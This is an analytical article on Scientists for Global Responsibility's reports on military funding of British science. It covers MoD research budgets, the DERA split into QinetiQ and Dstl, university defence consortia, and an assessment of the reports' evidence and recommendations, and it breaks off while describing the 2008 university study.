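# Soldiers in the Laboratory: Scientists for Global Responsibility's reports on military-funded science in the UK

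## Scientists for Global Responsibility and the organisation of UK military research

*Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2005), by Chris Langley, is a report on the role of military money and military companies in British science and engineering. Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a UK membership organisation that campaigns for what it calls ethical science, published it. *More Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2007), by Langley, Stuart Parkinson and Philip Webber, updated it. Both argue that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and the arms industry have too much say over what British scientists work on, and that security policy therefore relies on weapons and neglects the causes of conflict. Whether the argument holds depends partly on what counts as military research, and the British system makes that hard to settle.

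### The organisation and its researchers

SGR dates from 21 June 1992, when three groups agreed at a conference in London to merge. One was Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, which grew out of an advertisement that the physicist Mike Pentz placed in *New Scientist* in 1981. The other two, Electronics and Computing for Peace and Psychologists for Peace, started in the same period. Members of the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, which had campaigned on science policy since 1969, voted to dissolve it at about the time of the merger, and many of them joined SGR (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2012). SGR's roots are therefore mostly in the anti-nuclear movement of the early 1980s. It belongs to the International Network of Engineers and Scientists for Global Responsibility (INES), and it lists its principles as openness, accountability, peace, social justice and environmental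 sustainability.

SGR is a small organisation. The press release for the 2005 launch, *Military has too much influence over science and technology, says new report* (2005), gives its membership as about 600. *New ethical careers briefings tackle military and corporate involvement* (2006) gives a figure of about 850, but nearly all the growth came from a merger with Architects and Engineers for Social Responsibility, which had about 250 members and joined in October 2005.

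Langley did post-doctoral research in neurobiology at Cambridge and then spent more than twenty years in science policy and science communication, later running a consultancy for the non-profit sector. SGR's director, Parkinson, and its chair, Webber, edited the report. Parkinson began as an electronic engineer at a military company, left because of ethical concerns and took a doctorate in climate science. Webber had been a research scientist at Imperial College London for twelve years and co-wrote *London After the Bomb*, a bestselling account of what a nuclear attack would do to the city.

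The 2005 report was funded by the INES special projects fund, the Network for Social Change, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, the Martin Ryle Trust and individual SGR members. The same funders and the Polden Puckham Charitable Foundation supported the update. Neither list of funders includes a company, government department or research council, and SGR is an affiliate of INES. SGR is a campaigning body, and its predecessors were already steering young scientists away from military careers in 1991. Many of the report's figures come from government statistics and parliamentary answers, which anyone can check. The campaigning is more evident in the choice of comparisons and in words like "disproportionate".

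SGR's work up to 2008 appeared in four publications, whose dates writers sometimes confuse. SGR launched *Soldiers in the Laboratory* in Parliament on 19 January 2005. *Scientists or soldiers?* (2006), by Langley, is an eight-page careers briefing from January 2006. *More Soldiers in the Laboratory* has an August 2007 imprint, though some references date it to 2008, and SGR's own catalogue entry for it misdates the first report to 2007. *Behind Closed Doors* (2008), by Langley, Parkinson and Webber, is a study of military involvement at 16 universities. Its imprint is May 2008, but SGR released it on 12 June (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2008) and dates it to June.

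### Britain in 2003 and 2004

SGR began the project in 2003. Early that year, as the United States and Britain moved towards war in Iraq, it had published a short report attacking the government analysis behind the policy. Langley says SGR was also motivated by the many years without a sustained investigation of military influence on British science.

World military spending fell after the Cold War, and in 2000 it stood at $810 billion, about two-thirds of its 1985 peak. By 2003 it had risen to $956 billion, of which the United States accounted for over 40 per cent. In the summary, Langley attributes this reversal to the "War on Terror", but the chapter on military research places the low point in 1998, three years before the attacks of September 2001. The campaign against terrorism therefore seems to have sped up a rise that had already begun.

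Langley and colleagues put the cost of the Iraq war to Britain at £3.1 billion over the three years to March 2005. They also cite plans for the defence budget to grow by an average of 1.4 per cent a year in real terms from 2004/05 to 2007/08. A White Paper of December 2003 had confirmed a strategy based on forces that can fight far from home, which the MoD calls an expeditionary strategy in *The government's expenditure plans 2005-06 to 2007-08*. Langley's interest in this strategy was technical as much as political, because smaller forces that deploy quickly rely on guided missiles, drones and sensors, which in turn rely on scientists.

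### Research, development and procurement

Military spending on a guided missile includes research, development and procurement. Researchers might look for a material that is more sensitive to heat. In development, engineers turn the material into a seeker, fit it to a particular missile and test it until it works. Procurement is the order for several hundred of these missiles. Only the research looks much like what goes on in a university laboratory.

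According to Langley, the MoD does no basic or curiosity-driven research, strictly speaking. It has a research budget and a separate, far larger budget for buying equipment. The equipment budget also covers development, which companies normally do with the MoD as their customer. The non-nuclear research budget was £463 million for 2004/05. About a tenth of that went on inventive work with obvious military potential but no defined need yet. Most of the rest served known military needs or explored options for future equipment.

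Official terminology can make military research look like equipment purchasing. In a written answer of May 2004, published in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2004), the MoD put its planned research budget for 2003–04 at £449 million, alongside £4.6 billion of capital spending by the Defence Procurement Agency, which bought its equipment. In the same answer, the MoD warned that one government series defines "procurement" as the agency's spending plus the research budget.

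Later statistics separate research from development more cleanly. For 2009/10 the Ministry of Defence (2011) reported £0.6 billion on research and £1.2 billion on development. It also gave the changes since 2003/04, and working backwards from those puts research at about a quarter of the total in the period that Langley was writing about. (The same sum gives a total of around £2.2 billion for that year, somewhat below the £2.6 billion that Langley took from government science statistics. One may be a plan and the other an outturn.)

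Most of the military R&D money that SGR writes about pays for designing and testing equipment, and most of it goes to industry. Langley and colleagues make the second point themselves, and call the spending "arguably a major subsidy" to the companies. Whether it is a subsidy is a fair question, but a separate one from whether the military influences university science. The case for that influence has to rest on the smaller research budget, whatever the companies spend at universities, and forms of influence that no budget records.

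### How the money travels

The MoD contracts directly with companies for research and development, sometimes on a very large scale. Britain had committed £1.4 billion of public money to the collaborative development of a single aircraft, the Joint Strike Fighter. The MoD's own research establishments, the laboratories of the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) and the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, received around a third of the defence R&D budget in the late 1990s.

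Universities mostly received MoD research money indirectly. In March 2003 Lewis Moonie, the defence minister responsible for science, told Parliament that since 1998 almost all the MoD's research work had gone to DERA and, after 2001, to its two successors, which subcontracted some of it to universities and industry. The MoD kept no central record of the subcontracts, and Moonie said that compiling one would cost too much. The sums it could identify were small. Three universities had received £591,000 directly between 1999 and 2003, and ten had received £2.6 million for their role in research consortia. Langley reports these figures with some exasperation, understandably, since when the MoD pays a laboratory that then pays a chemistry department, the MoD's accounts show only the payment to the laboratory.

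The research councils, of which there were seven at the time, are public bodies that award grants to university researchers in fields such as medicine, engineering and particle physics. Their budgets are civil, but several of them ran a Joint Grants Scheme with the MoD for research of "defence relevance". Each project had a liaison officer from a body such as the Aldermaston weapons establishment or the Meteorological Office. The scheme made 210 awards between 1999 and 2003, worth £24.7 million in all, or just under £5 million a year. It encouraged researchers to publish openly, so the complaint of secrecy does not fit it well.

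Newer arrangements mixed the funders more thoroughly. In 2002 the MoD launched the Defence Technology Centre, a type of consortium in which companies and universities work together on one field of military technology. The MoD offered each centre up to £5 million a year and expected the consortium to contribute up to half the total cost. The Defence and Aerospace Research Partnerships combined money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the trade department, the MoD and industry. Langley and colleagues note in *Behind Closed Doors* that the university groups in all such partnerships also had non-military funding. A grant that a research council records as civil science may therefore support a project led by an arms company.

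### From one agency to Dstl and QinetiQ

The MoD reorganised the laboratories at the centre of this system twice in six years. On 1 April 1995 it combined its Defence Research Agency with some twelve other science and technology offices to form DERA, according to *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending auditor. Langley counts thirty laboratories and other establishments, probably because the Defence Research Agency was itself made up of several bodies. The thirty included Porton Down, the centre for chemical and biological defence, and Malvern, which worked on radar and signals.

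DERA was soon short of money. Between 1992 and 1998 the MoD's research budget fell faster than the defence budget as a whole, dropping by over 40 per cent in real terms to less than £500 million. (It then stayed roughly level, so the rise in military spending after 2001 at first did little for MoD research.) In October 1997 DERA's management set out five options for its future, including private investment, and in July 1998 the government chose a public-private partnership in its Strategic Defence Review.

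The MoD at first wanted to privatise nearly everything, but the US Department of Defense objected. The National Audit Office attributes the objection to concern about sensitive work, such as the units that handled collaboration with foreign laboratories. Langley also cites sensitive information, but adds competition and a threat to American profits. The MoD then drew up a new plan that kept about a quarter of the staff in the public sector.

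The split took effect on 1 July 2001. Around three-quarters of DERA became QinetiQ, at first wholly owned by the government. The rest stayed inside the MoD as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl, to do work that the minister said "could not appropriately be transferred to the private sector" (Hansard 2002). In February 2003 the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought 33.8 per cent of QinetiQ, and managers and staff took another 3.7 per cent. The company floated on the London Stock Exchange in February 2006. QinetiQ was therefore partly state-owned and partly private the whole time Langley was preparing the first report.

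QinetiQ advised the MoD on what equipment to buy while also working as a commercial supplier, the kind of overlap that worries SGR. The MoD set up a compliance regime to protect the independence of the advice. In 2007 the National Audit Office found that the regime appeared to be working as intended, but expected protecting that independence to get harder as the company grew. The split also moved scientists from government to industry in the statistics without necessarily changing their work. By 2009/10 almost 90 per cent of MoD research and development took place outside the department, and some of that share must come from this reclassification. SGR later used freedom of information requests to get information from universities and ministries, but these requests apply to public bodies, and a private company need not answer them.

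### Dual-use research and spin-out

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, Rolls-Royce led a partnership on aircraft engine materials with six universities and a former DERA materials centre. An alloy that lasts longer in a hot turbine is equally useful in airliners and fighters.

Spin-out is the conversion of military technology to civilian use, and it usually comes later. In one of Langley's examples, work at the MoD's signals laboratory at Malvern led to liquid-crystal displays, and flat screens are now widespread. Yet GEC, a British electronics company with defence contracts for such displays, never built a civilian business on them. Langley uses this case to argue that military inventions do not automatically become civilian products.

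The engine alloy and liquid crystals both show why "military research" is hard to count. The alloy research is partly military if classified by its funder, and both military and civilian if classified by its purpose. Classifying it by company doesn't settle the matter, because the company sells to both airlines and air forces. The money for liquid crystals was military when the MoD spent it, but much of the benefit came years later in products sold in shops, which no annual table of spending can show. Civilian research also has military uses. By 2005 civilian firms were well ahead of military ones in electronics and computing, and armed forces were buying their products off the shelf, so a good deal of civilian research ended up in military equipment without being counted in any military total.

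Langley borrows a rule from Jordi Molas-Gallart, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, which counts what defence agencies spend plus any public programme earmarked for defence. It is probably the best rule available, and Langley applies it only "where possible". It can overcount, because an MoD grant for work with obvious civilian uses counts as wholly military, and undercount, because a research council grant that helps an arms company's project may not count at all. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Spain ranked near the top of the European table for the military share of government research, alongside Britain, but Langley suspects that this may reflect where Spanish "government" funding comes from more than what Spanish scientists were doing.

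## Soldiers in the Laboratory, 2005: evidence, argument and reception

Langley uses these awkward statistics to argue that the military pays for a large share of British research and development. This money, together with the seats that arms companies hold on official committees, is said to give the military sector influence over what scientists study. In Langley's view, the sector thinks of security mainly as superior force and so favours research on weapons, which leaves too little attention for climate change, poverty and the causes of war. Langley concludes that the government should move a large part of the money to these subjects. A reader could accept that the military share is large but doubt the rest of the argument, or could want the money moved for reasons unrelated to influence, as a pacifist might.

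### Method and missing data

In talks later in 2005, Langley described the project as a literature survey, with some interviews, discussions and web material. The numbers come mostly from official statistics and parliamentary answers. The project did not survey scientists or sample grants, so its method is much better for finding out who pays whom than what researchers would have done with funding from other sources.

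Even the information on who funds whom has large gaps, which Langley openly acknowledges. Many universities known to have military funding refused to give details. Cranfield University's press office replied that its sponsors would not want anyone to know who they were or what they supported. A table of university links carries a note that the military funds an unknown number of other projects. The timing was also unlucky, as the acknowledgements are dated October 2004, three months before the Freedom of Information Act came fully into force. Langley tends to treat the refusals as a sign of extensive military involvement. They may be, but a university can be just as secretive about a small contract.

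### The military share of public research

Langley's main figure is the £2.6 billion that the MoD spent on research and development in 2003/04, about 30 per cent of all public R&D spending, though elsewhere Langley gives £2.6 billion as the planned figure for 2004/05. SGR estimates that military companies added roughly £100 million. It based this estimate on data for 2000/01 and discussions with government statisticians, and a note in the report cautions that the MoD funds much of the companies' spending. Langley ranks Britain second in the world for government spending on military R&D.

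The staff figures are older, dating from 1999/2000, when the government employed 29,677 people in research and development and 12,047 of them (40 per cent) worked for the MoD. Langley gives the percentage in the present tense, but the break-up of the defence laboratories in 2001 had since moved thousands of staff to QinetiQ, so the share was probably a good deal lower by 2005.

The 30 per cent figure is sound for research and development combined, but the military's share of science in the ordinary sense, research without development, was much smaller, though still substantial. If £2.6 billion is 30 per cent, total public spending on R&D was about £8.7 billion, and the MoD's non-nuclear research budget of £463 million was about 5 per cent of that. Excluding the rest of the MoD's money from the total raises the share to about 7 per cent. Including research on nuclear weapons would raise it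 somewhat further.

### Seats on committees

Langley maps the committees that advise the government on defence technology in a full-page chart adapted from one by the Campaign Against Arms Trade, which opposes arms exports. At the centre is the National Defence and Aerospace Systems Panel. It reports to the MoD, and its job is to align the MoD's research spending with that of industry and the research councils. The chart shows 18 members, although the report's text gives the number as 16. Of the 18, ten come from companies and trade associations, four from government and four from elsewhere, mainly universities.

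Soldiers in the Laboratory concludes that company representatives "dominate" the official panels. In the chart, industry has an outright majority on nine of the fifteen bodies whose make-up is given. The exceptions include the National Defence Industries Council, which exists to bring the MoD together with its suppliers but has nine members from industry and eleven from government. "Dominate" is a bit strong for the system as a whole, but it fits many of the panels.

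It is much harder to tell what the companies did with their seats. Langley credits most of the new university partnerships to Foresight, a government programme in which panels of industrialists and academics picked promising technologies, and notes that topics from the defence advisory committees, such as human factors, reappear in the Defence Technology Centres. This is the report's best evidence that committees shaped research, but it includes no minutes and no example of a panel that redirected a programme against the wishes of officials or scientists. The MoD buys aircraft, so it would presumably want human factors research on how pilots use them, whoever sat on the committee.

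### Consortia with universities

The MoD chose the preferred bidders for the first three Defence Technology Centres in November 2002. General Dynamics, an American arms company, led the centre for data and information fusion, which means combining readings from many sensors into one picture. The centre planned for around 40 full-time researchers and 25 postgraduate students, working with Cambridge, Imperial College London and several other universities. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, led a centre for remote sensing with eleven universities. A joint venture between BAE Systems and the engineering firm GKN led the human factors centre. MoD funding ran for three to five years, and each consortium negotiated the ownership of inventions separately.

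The Towers of Excellence, which began in July 2002, brought government laboratories, companies and universities together to work on a major sub-system of a weapon or vehicle. By 2004 there were four, on guided weapons, radar, underwater sensors and synthetic environments (computer simulations), and the planners were considering up to 25. The planners wanted products that would sell, and meant to discourage technology for its own sake.

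The Defence and Aerospace Research Partnerships were closer to civilian engineering. For example, BAE Systems' research centre led one on modelling turbulence, which matters in the design of any aircraft. Six were active and two more were under discussion. The programme was worth around £18 million from all funders in 2002–03.

These sums are small next to the headline figure of £2.6 billion. The partnerships' £18 million, the MoD's maximum of £15 million a year for three Defence Technology Centres and the Joint Grants Scheme's £5 million a year total £38 million, or about 1.5 per cent of it. Langley gives no figure for the Towers. Still, a small sum can matter a great deal to a radar group, and it may attract matching money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

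Companies also dealt with universities directly. Rolls-Royce supported over 20 University Technology Centres at 15 universities, covering civil as well as military engines. GKN funded a professorship at Cambridge, where students demanded safeguards and the local MP urged the vice-chancellor to accept them. BAE Systems supported around 40 specialist schools and set up a "virtual university" that awarded certificates in management. QinetiQ offered scholarships and work placements. Langley counts much of this as public relations and recruitment, which seems right. Both are forms of influence, but neither is evidence that a scientist chose a different research question.

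Money for radar research produces radar research, but it is harder to tell what other work it displaces. One could find out by comparing departments before and after the money arrived, or by asking researchers which projects they had dropped, but Langley does neither. The report's best quantitative evidence of a funder's influence comes from medicine, in an analysis of 370 drug trials which found that company-funded trials reached conclusions more favourable to the drug. Langley asks whether the same might happen in other partnerships. It might, but the sponsor of a drug trial wants a particular result, which is usually not true of someone funding a study of turbulence.

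### Nanotechnology and the other case studies

Four case studies, on biological sciences, nanotechnology, missile defence and new nuclear weapons, are meant to show how the military influences research. The biology study describes a real change in research, in which some American scientists gave up work on dangerous microbes. They did so because of the cost and trouble of new security rules, not because of military funding. On missile defence, Langley describes a British centre with £5 million a year of government funding. The nuclear study centres on an investment of more than £2 billion in the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, where few would dispute the military's influence over research.

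Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of billionths of a metre, is a better test because in 2004 it was new and most of its uses were undecided. Langley argues that early funders matter most in such a field because once one line of technology is established, better alternatives may never be properly tried, an effect known as lock-in. Military funders also brought secrecy when the public needed to know about risks such as the lung irritation seen in rats exposed to nanometre-sized Teflon particles. Langley cites a warning from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering that close ties to the military could make the public less willing to accept the technology's benefits.

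The American evidence is strong. The Department of Defense spent $322 million on nanotechnology, more than any other agency and about 40 per cent of a federal programme of just over $800 million. In 2002 the US Army gave a $50 million grant to create an institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design a "21st century battlesuit".

In Britain, by contrast, the largest sum in the case study is £90 million over six years from the trade department, for commercial purposes. The MoD shared the cost of an £18 million set of university collaborations with three research councils, and it helped to fund a QinetiQ process for making nanomaterials. Langley speculates that, because MIT had a partnership with Cambridge, future joint work "may involve" military nanotechnology. Langley recommends that MoD funding for emerging technologies stay below 10 per cent of civil public funding, but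 gives no total for the MoD, so readers cannot tell whether Britain was already under that limit.

### Disappointing spin-out

Langley collects a fair amount of evidence that military research rarely leads easily to civilian products, though its defenders often cite such products as a benefit to the public. In a 2004 study of the engineering company Vickers, Mort and Spinardi found that both Vickers and the electronics firm Ferranti had dropped successful civilian work, and that British manufacturers able to serve both markets tended to prefer the military one. An American study from 1992 found that turning a military invention into a product takes costly further engineering.

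Government schemes to share defence research with industry had a poor record. From around 1994 the defence laboratories set up Dual-Use Technology Centres, six of them by 1998, where companies could join projects with both military and civilian uses. Molas-Gallart and Sinclair found that conflicting priorities and potential conflicts of interest made the centres' job difficult, and Langley could not find out what happened to them after 2001. Pathfinder, a scheme that gave industry early access to the laboratories' research from 1992, seems to have lapsed.

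As counterexamples, Langley lists radar, carbon fibre and the American satellite navigation system GPS, whose equipment market had reached $3.5 billion. "Disappointing" is probably still a fair verdict, but it rests on individual cases, with no estimate of the overall return and no comparison with civil research, much of which also never becomes a product. It also applies only to the economic argument for military research, since a missile seeker with no civilian use may still be what the MoD wanted.

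### Narrow security and neglected needs

As evidence that the military's idea of security is narrow, Langley notes that only about 6 per cent of the MoD's budget went on conflict prevention. The figure is less telling because the MoD shared this responsibility with the Foreign Office and the aid department, through two Conflict Prevention Pools worth £124 million. Langley mistakenly puts the pools at about 0.03 per cent of UK military spending. Against a defence budget of £29.2 billion, they were about 0.4 per cent, which is still very little.

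In 1998 the government spent $4.6 million on renewable energy research and $4 billion on military research and development, almost 900 times as much. Newer programmes had narrowed the gap by 2004, including £28 million from the research councils and £29.9 million from the Carbon Trust, a government-funded company. Even with this funding, renewable energy seems to have been underfunded.

The 1990s offer a rough test of whether military spending caused the neglect of energy research. Langley reports that the MoD cut its research budgets by half between 1990 and 2000. If military research had been crowding out energy research, energy research should have gained funding. But according to figures Langley quotes, public spending on energy research and development in the United States, the European Union and Britain together fell by 35 per cent between 1985 and 1998. Langley attributes some of the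 drop to privatisation. Evidently, cutting military research doesn't by itself increase spending on renewable energy, so a government that wanted to use the savings that way would have to redirect them deliberately.

### Moving a third to a half

Langley recommends that, in the near term, one-third to one-half of military research and development funds go to peacebuilding, environmental problems and poverty instead. A public review would settle the exact amount. On a budget of £2.6 billion, the shift would be between £0.87 billion and £1.3 billion a year.

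If the government had closed down all of the MoD's non-nuclear research, which had a budget of £463 million, it would still have needed another £0.4 billion to £0.84 billion to meet the targets. Adding Aldermaston's entire running cost, about £300 million a year, would not have met even the lower target. Most of the money would therefore have had to come from development, meaning the aircraft, missiles and ships that companies were designing for the MoD. Langley seems willing to accept this, and writes that a "very significant fraction" of the £6 billion equipment budget could be moved as well.

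So the proposal is mainly about which weapons Britain should develop, and it would mostly affect engineers in industry. Some of them could presumably work on landmine clearance or renewable energy, both on Langley's list. It is less clear how quickly those fields could absorb the money, since even the lower target is fifteen times the combined value of the two new energy programmes, each of which was to run for several years.

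Langley does not show how the fraction was calculated. The case for it is ethical and relies largely on non-offensive defence, the idea that a country's armed forces should be able to defend it but not to attack others. Britain would give up its nuclear weapons and its long-range aircraft, missiles and warships, and would need much less military research. Langley cites New Zealand and Switzerland as countries whose policies come close, though neither has had Britain's commitments abroad. Langley also accepts humanitarian intervention under strict conditions: an imminent threat of mass killing, approval by the UN Security Council and no remaining alternative. These two ideas conflict, because forces that cannot travel far cannot stop a massacre on another continent. Langley uses both to criticise British policy but does not say how much long-range capability Britain should keep.

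The rest of the fifteen recommendations vary in ambition. Langley asks the government to stop all work on new nuclear weapons and to review the 1958 agreement under which Britain and the United States share nuclear weapons technology. Langley also recommends that professional bodies reduce or end their financial ties with the military until policy changes. Individual scientists should find out about military interests in their field, then either press for change from inside or avoid military work. Organisations that receive MoD money, directly or through Dstl or QinetiQ, should disclose its source, extent and purpose, and academic papers should acknowledge military funding. Disclosure is the best supported of these proposals, because the trouble Langley had in getting basic information justifies it even to a reader who thinks military research is money well spent.

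### Reception in January 2005

Ian Gibson, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, and the biologist Steven Rose of the Open University were among the speakers at the launch, which was held by Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) itself. SGR's press release quotes Rose's complaint that since 1945 no other European country had spent as large a share of its research money on military technology as the UK, which he called "a huge waste of scientific resource". Rose hoped that the next election would produce a government willing to change this.

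The report got a respectable amount of attention for the work of a small organisation. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Military influence project*, which lists the project's publications and press coverage, includes articles in *Nature* and *The Guardian* on 20 January. It also lists "The best defence" in *New Scientist*, but Langley wrote that article, so it is not independent coverage. Times Higher Education's *New report calls on UK government to divert military R&D funds* (2005) came from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, and mostly summarises the report.

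Press coverage was sometimes less careful than the report. *The Guardian*, as quoted in the blog post *Questionable priorities* (2005), reported that the MoD funded almost a third of public spending "on research", omitting "and development". It also stated that young researchers had switched to weapons-based work, and *Times Higher Education* printed a similar claim. Langley gives no figures on researchers changing fields and says only that people who join a military-funded team are likely to stay in the sector.

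No reply from the MoD, the arms companies or the universities is known, and the Times Higher Education item does not include one. The MoD could have objected that most of the £2.6 billion was spent on developing equipment, and the universities could have published the contracts Langley had asked about.

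## The 2007 update and the 2008 university study: tracing military money in universities

When Langley was researching the first report, many universities refused to give details of their military funding. SGR tried again in *More Soldiers in the Laboratory* (August 2007) and *Behind Closed Doors* (June 2008), this time with the Freedom of Information Act in force. The results suggest that universities received less than 1 per cent of the MoD's research and development money, but also that official statistics may omit much of their funding from other military sources.

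### Two new strategies and a flat budget

The MoD had published two strategies since the first report. The Defence Industrial Strategy of December 2005 set out how the ministry would work with arms companies, including alternatives to competitive bidding. The Defence Technology Strategy of October 2006 listed the technologies that needed more research, from submarines to nanotechnology, and offered studentships and fellowships in military fields. It also called for closer ties between universities and Dstl and QinetiQ, the two successors to the old defence laboratories.

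Langley and colleagues think industry groups clearly did much to shape both strategies. There is decent evidence that these groups were involved in the technology strategy, because the MoD had already announced that it would work on it with the National Defence Industries Council. But it is as hard to tell what the companies changed as it was with the committee seats in 2005.

British spending barely changed. The MoD still planned to spend £2.6 billion on research and development in 2006/07, and Britain now ranked third in the world, behind the United States and Russia. Most of the growth described in the briefing was in the United States, where spending rose 57 per cent in real terms between 2001 and 2007. Langley and colleagues complain that the House of Commons Defence Committee wanted Britain to catch up. They do not mention that when the committee asked the MoD's chief scientific adviser,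 Roy Anderson, whether Britain needed to spend more to keep its position, he answered "not at the moment" (The Register, 2007).

### Asking for the records

The MoD had long avoided disclosing its contracts with universities. In 1992 a defence minister told Parliament that the ministry's "consistent policy" was to leave it to the institutions to confirm their involvement (Hansard, 1992). The new Freedom of Information Act gave SGR a right to ask, but a university could refuse any request that it expected to cost more than £450 to answer, and a central government department could refuse above £600. Requests were more likely to exceed these limits when nobody had compiled the records.

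Langley and colleagues describe the first replies from ministries and some universities as "slow, evasive and obfuscating". The trade department could not supply detailed figures for its funding of university work in defence areas. SGR complained about how the MoD had handled its requests, and an internal review in the summer of 2006 found several errors and ruled in SGR's favour.

As its example of evasion, the briefing cites an MoD official's statement that universities in the Towers of Excellence might receive money through subcontractors, but that the MoD had "no visibility on this". This may simply have been true, since the MoD had told Parliament in 2003 that it kept no central record of subcontracts. According to the notes, the statement came from an October 2006 communication that also supplied nearly all the briefing's figures on MoD money in universities. So the complaint seems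 to have worked fairly well, at least for the money the MoD had records of.

### Four routes and £22 million

The MoD estimated that its science and technology programme provided £22 million to British universities in 2005/06. There were four main routes:

- Dstl and QinetiQ subcontracted work to universities. Dstl spent about £5 million a year at 60 universities, and QinetiQ placed about £2.5 million of MoD subcontracts.
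- The Joint Grants Scheme combined MoD and research council money.
- The Defence Technology Centres and three Interdisciplinary Research Centres, two of them in nanotechnology, funded university groups.
- The MoD paid about £220,000 directly.

Universities in the four Defence Technology Centres received £6.4 million between them, bringing the amounts listed to about £14 million. That leaves £8 million for the joint grants and the Interdisciplinary Research Centres. The joint grants had earlier run at just under £5 million a year, so the total looks about right.

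The figures for the aerospace partnerships are more confusing. The briefing's main text describes seven partnerships involving 16 universities, but a box lists 14 projects at seven universities. Perhaps one count is of partnerships and the other of research council grants, but the briefing does not explain the difference.

The £22 million is about 0.85 per cent of £2.6 billion. Langley (2008), in *Universities, the military, and the means of destruction in the United Kingdom*, writes of a marked growth in military funding for universities, but also puts their share of defence research and development at around 2 per cent in 1994–95. The two percentages do not show growth, although they may not cover the same contracts.

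Langley and colleagues accept that the sums are small, but give four reasons why they matter. One is that the MoD's figure leaves out funding from companies, other departments and foreign governments. This is correct, and the omitted funding is not trivial. The MoD's estimate presumably excludes, for example, a programme on unmanned aircraft worth over £6 million, which BAE Systems and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council ran at ten universities.

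They also argue that dual-use research makes accurate figures hard to compile. It does, but the resulting total could as easily be too high as too low.

The briefing's most interesting argument is that, after 18 physics and 28 chemistry departments had closed since 1997, those that remained would find it harder to do without military money or to criticise the people who provided it. That would explain how a small sum could have a large effect, but showing it would require the military share of some departments' income, which the briefing does not give. The closest figures are for Cambridge, in *Behind Closed Doors*. In 2004/05 the aerospace and military sector provided 11 per cent of the university's research income from British industry, and military sources provided 15 per cent of its research income from overseas. Together these come to roughly £4 million, and the percentages exclude grants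 from British research councils and charities.

The last reason is that military doctrine narrows the research agenda. SGR is trying to establish this conclusion, so it can't also use it as evidence.

The supply of people may offer a better argument. Langley reports that a centre run by Loughborough University and BAE Systems supplied the company with a thousand systems engineers between July 2004 and the end of 2005. Some of them might otherwise have worked on wind turbines or medical equipment, and a table of research grants would not show that change.

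### Robotics and the Revolution in Military Affairs

This doctrine, the Revolution in Military Affairs, is an approach to war based on precision weapons, sensors and computer networks. Langley and colleagues trace it to the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who observed in 1982 that long-range precision weapons could defeat an enemy quickly once they were linked to a network that gathers intelligence from the whole battlefield. The idea became more widely known in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and the British military adopted it by working closely with the Americans. Its supporters hope for quick victories with few casualties, especially on their own side.

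Robots suit this way of fighting because they can collect information and deliver weapons without putting a pilot at risk. *Predators, drones and robofly* (SGR Newsletter, 2007) points out that robots also depend on the rest of the network, including satellite navigation.

Britain's main university programme in this area was a new Defence Technology Centre called Systems Engineering for Autonomous Systems. Its university members were Bath, Heriot-Watt, Imperial College London, Leicester, Liverpool and Loughborough. They received £2.2 million in 2005/06, about a third of the £6.4 million that the four centres allocated to universities. The centre for remote sensing allocated £1.6 million to twelve universities, and the centres for data fusion and human factors allocated £1.3 million each.

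Companies probably kept most of the money in these consortia. Penney reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal that the remote sensing centre had £15 million of MoD funding for its first three years. At £5 million a year, the universities' £1.6 million would be about a third.

Langley and colleagues do not list the robotics centre's projects, so it is harder to say what its money paid for. The MoD had invited bids for work on "autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles", which could carry supplies or cameras as well as missiles. In discussing the remote sensing centre, Langley and colleagues warn that sensors able to detect people and vehicles at longer range cannot identify which of them are of military importance. SGR returns to this problem in its later work on autonomous weapons.

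Their main criticism of the doctrine comes from Iraq. The American-led coalition quickly defeated Saddam Hussein's army, but then failed to defeat an insurgency that it outnumbered by five to ten times. Precision weapons also helped less than their supporters had hoped. A laser-guided missile can hit the right building, but insurgents hid among civilians, and the explosion was often large enough to kill the neighbours. Langley and colleagues cite the monitoring group Iraq Body Count, which found that the ratio of children to adults among the dead was higher for high-technology weapons than for handheld firearms and roadside bombs.

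This is strong evidence against relying on technology to win a war of occupation, but weaker evidence against the research. The initial defeat of the Iraqi army went much as Ogarkov had predicted, and the Defence Technology Strategy also called for vehicles that could better withstand explosives, an obvious need in an insurgency. The briefing uses a total of at least 70,000 civilian deaths to show the doctrine's failings, but insurgents and militias killed many of those people. The ratio of children to adults among the casualties indicates how indiscriminate a weapon is, not how many people it kills.

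### Military, health and energy research

Langley and colleagues argue that military research crowds out more useful work. They report that in 2004 the governments of industrialised countries spent $85 billion on military research and development, $50 billion on health and environmental protection, and less than $1 billion on renewable energy. The British figures were £2.6 billion for defence and £1.4 billion for health and the environment in 2004/05, and £37 million for renewable energy in 2005.

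The categories do not match well. The defence figure includes development, which the MoD pays for as the customer. In medicine, drug companies pay for much of the equivalent work, so it does not appear in government spending. Some university research on health and the environment probably also falls under "advancement of knowledge", the only category larger than defence in the British statistics. Renewable energy is a single branch of energy research, but it is compared with the whole of defence.

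A rough correction is to count only the MoD's non-nuclear research budget of £463 million. On that basis, government spending on health and environmental research was about three times as large as the MoD's, which reverses SGR's comparison. The MoD still spent about 12 times as much as the government spent on renewable energy, compared with 70 times on SGR's figures. That gap was about to narrow, because the government had pledged an average of £50 million a year for ten years to a new energy technologies programme.

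### Who answered in 2008

For *Behind Closed Doors*, SGR chose nine universities known to attract significant military funding, such as Cambridge and Imperial College London, and picked seven more at random from the rest of the sector. It sent information requests to 14 of the 16, asking how much each had received from the MoD, Dstl and seven large companies, where the money went, and what publications and posts it had supported. SGR also wrote to vice-chancellors, researchers and companies.

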